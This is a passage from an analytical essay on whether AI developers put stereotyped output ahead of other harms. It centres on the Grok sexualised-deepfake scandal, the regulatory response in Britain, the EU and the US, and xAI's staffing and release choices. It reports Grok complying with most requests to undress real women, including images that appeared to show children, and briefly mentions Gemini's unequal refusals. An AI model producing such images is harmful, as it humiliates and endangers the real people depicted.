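xAI provides a harsher test. Its chatbot Grok is built into X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns, and in December 2025 the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images there. People soon used them to undress real women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. These are estimates, and Musk said he was not aware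 of any naked images of minors. A separate study by AI Forensics, reported by Computer Weekly, looked at images in 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. In 53% of them someone wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

Users asked Grok for these images, so they didn't come from a stereotyped default, and they harmed identifiable people, which makes the harm different from a representational one. But a tool that strangers use mostly to humiliate women is sexist by any ordinary meaning of the word. If the images count as sexist output, xAI plainly did not put that harm first. If they count only as sexual content, xAI neglected a serious harm of another kind while Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" rivals. The scandal is therefore evidence against any claim that developers in general put racist and sexist output first, but not against the same claim about Google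 or OpenAI.

The most detailed account of how it happened is a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, based on documents and accounts from more than half a dozen former employees. In meetings, Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people talked to the chatbot. xAI had once told staff to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it, but had reversed that instruction by the summer of 2025. One worker on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone.

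Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views, and six months later the company made image editing available to everyone. This weakens the argument that one viral picture is enough to make a company act. Whether a company acts may depend on whether it expects to lose users over the scandal. Grok's daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with December.

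After the backlash, xAI first limited image generation to paying users. In mid-January, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes, but only in places where such images are illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such images in the Grok app. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem persisted.

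### What regulators did about it

Governments responded much more forcefully to Grok than to Gemini's pictures. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026), and the European Commission opened one on 26 January (The Herald, *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). On 3 February, French authorities searched X's Paris offices (Branch, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, 2026). The same day, the UK's data protection regulator announced its own inquiry (Macfarlanes, *X marks the spot*).

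Results have been slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, is still open. Ofcom has narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see some pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act didn't cover images made that way.

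The European case was also unresolved in early December. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce its existing ones.

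Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems designed to make such material and systems whose lack of reasonable safeguards makes it foreseeable and reproducible. The second group could include a general-purpose generator like Grok. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through, said the people these apps affect are "overwhelmingly women".

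In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 covers people who publish intimate images, including computer-generated ones, without consent. Action against Grok's developer has come mostly from the states. California opened an investigation in January, and Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law on 23 November (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. The state is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. The developer, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

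A developer in Europe can now break the law by leaving out safeguards against sexual deepfakes, but no European rule sets how many of the doctors in its generated images must be women. If companies respond to legal risk, they should be putting more work into preventing deepfakes than into changing the race and gender their models show by default.

### Evidence that would show priorities directly

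Staffing figures would be more useful than anything in a system card, but the few available are hard to interpret. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and X had separate safety staff. The figure therefore shows that xAI spent little on preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't show that the company spent the money on something else.

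According to a report carried by KEYT, Musk told a meeting shortly before the scandal that he was unhappy with the restrictions on Grok's image generator, and three members of the small safety team, including the head of product safety, announced their departures around the same time. xAI has since advertised for more safety staff, including people to work on abuse and child safety.

For Google, the nearest equivalent is the insiders' accounts of how much effort went into diversity, which are hard to reconcile. No developer has published a budget dividing staff time between stereotypes, hate, sexual images, fraud and biology, which would settle the question. Virginia and Oregon may obtain something close to it through their court cases, where they can demand internal documents, but their complaints so far draw heavily on press reports.

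Release decisions are easier for outsiders to see, and they are most informative when one company treats two harms differently in the same product. In March 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-4o image generator despite its known skew towards men and white people, but withheld edits to realistic photos of children until it could decide whether they were safe.

In 2024, Google kept images of people switched off in Gemini for six months over errors about race and gender, longer than it has publicly withheld the feature for anything else. This is some evidence that it puts such errors before other harms, but most of them came from over-correction and unequal refusals, so the decision doesn't show that Google put stereotypes first. Its 2022 decision to hold back a demo of the first Imagen, partly over bias, fits the common claim better, and Google made that decision before it had a rival like ChatGPT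 to catch up with.
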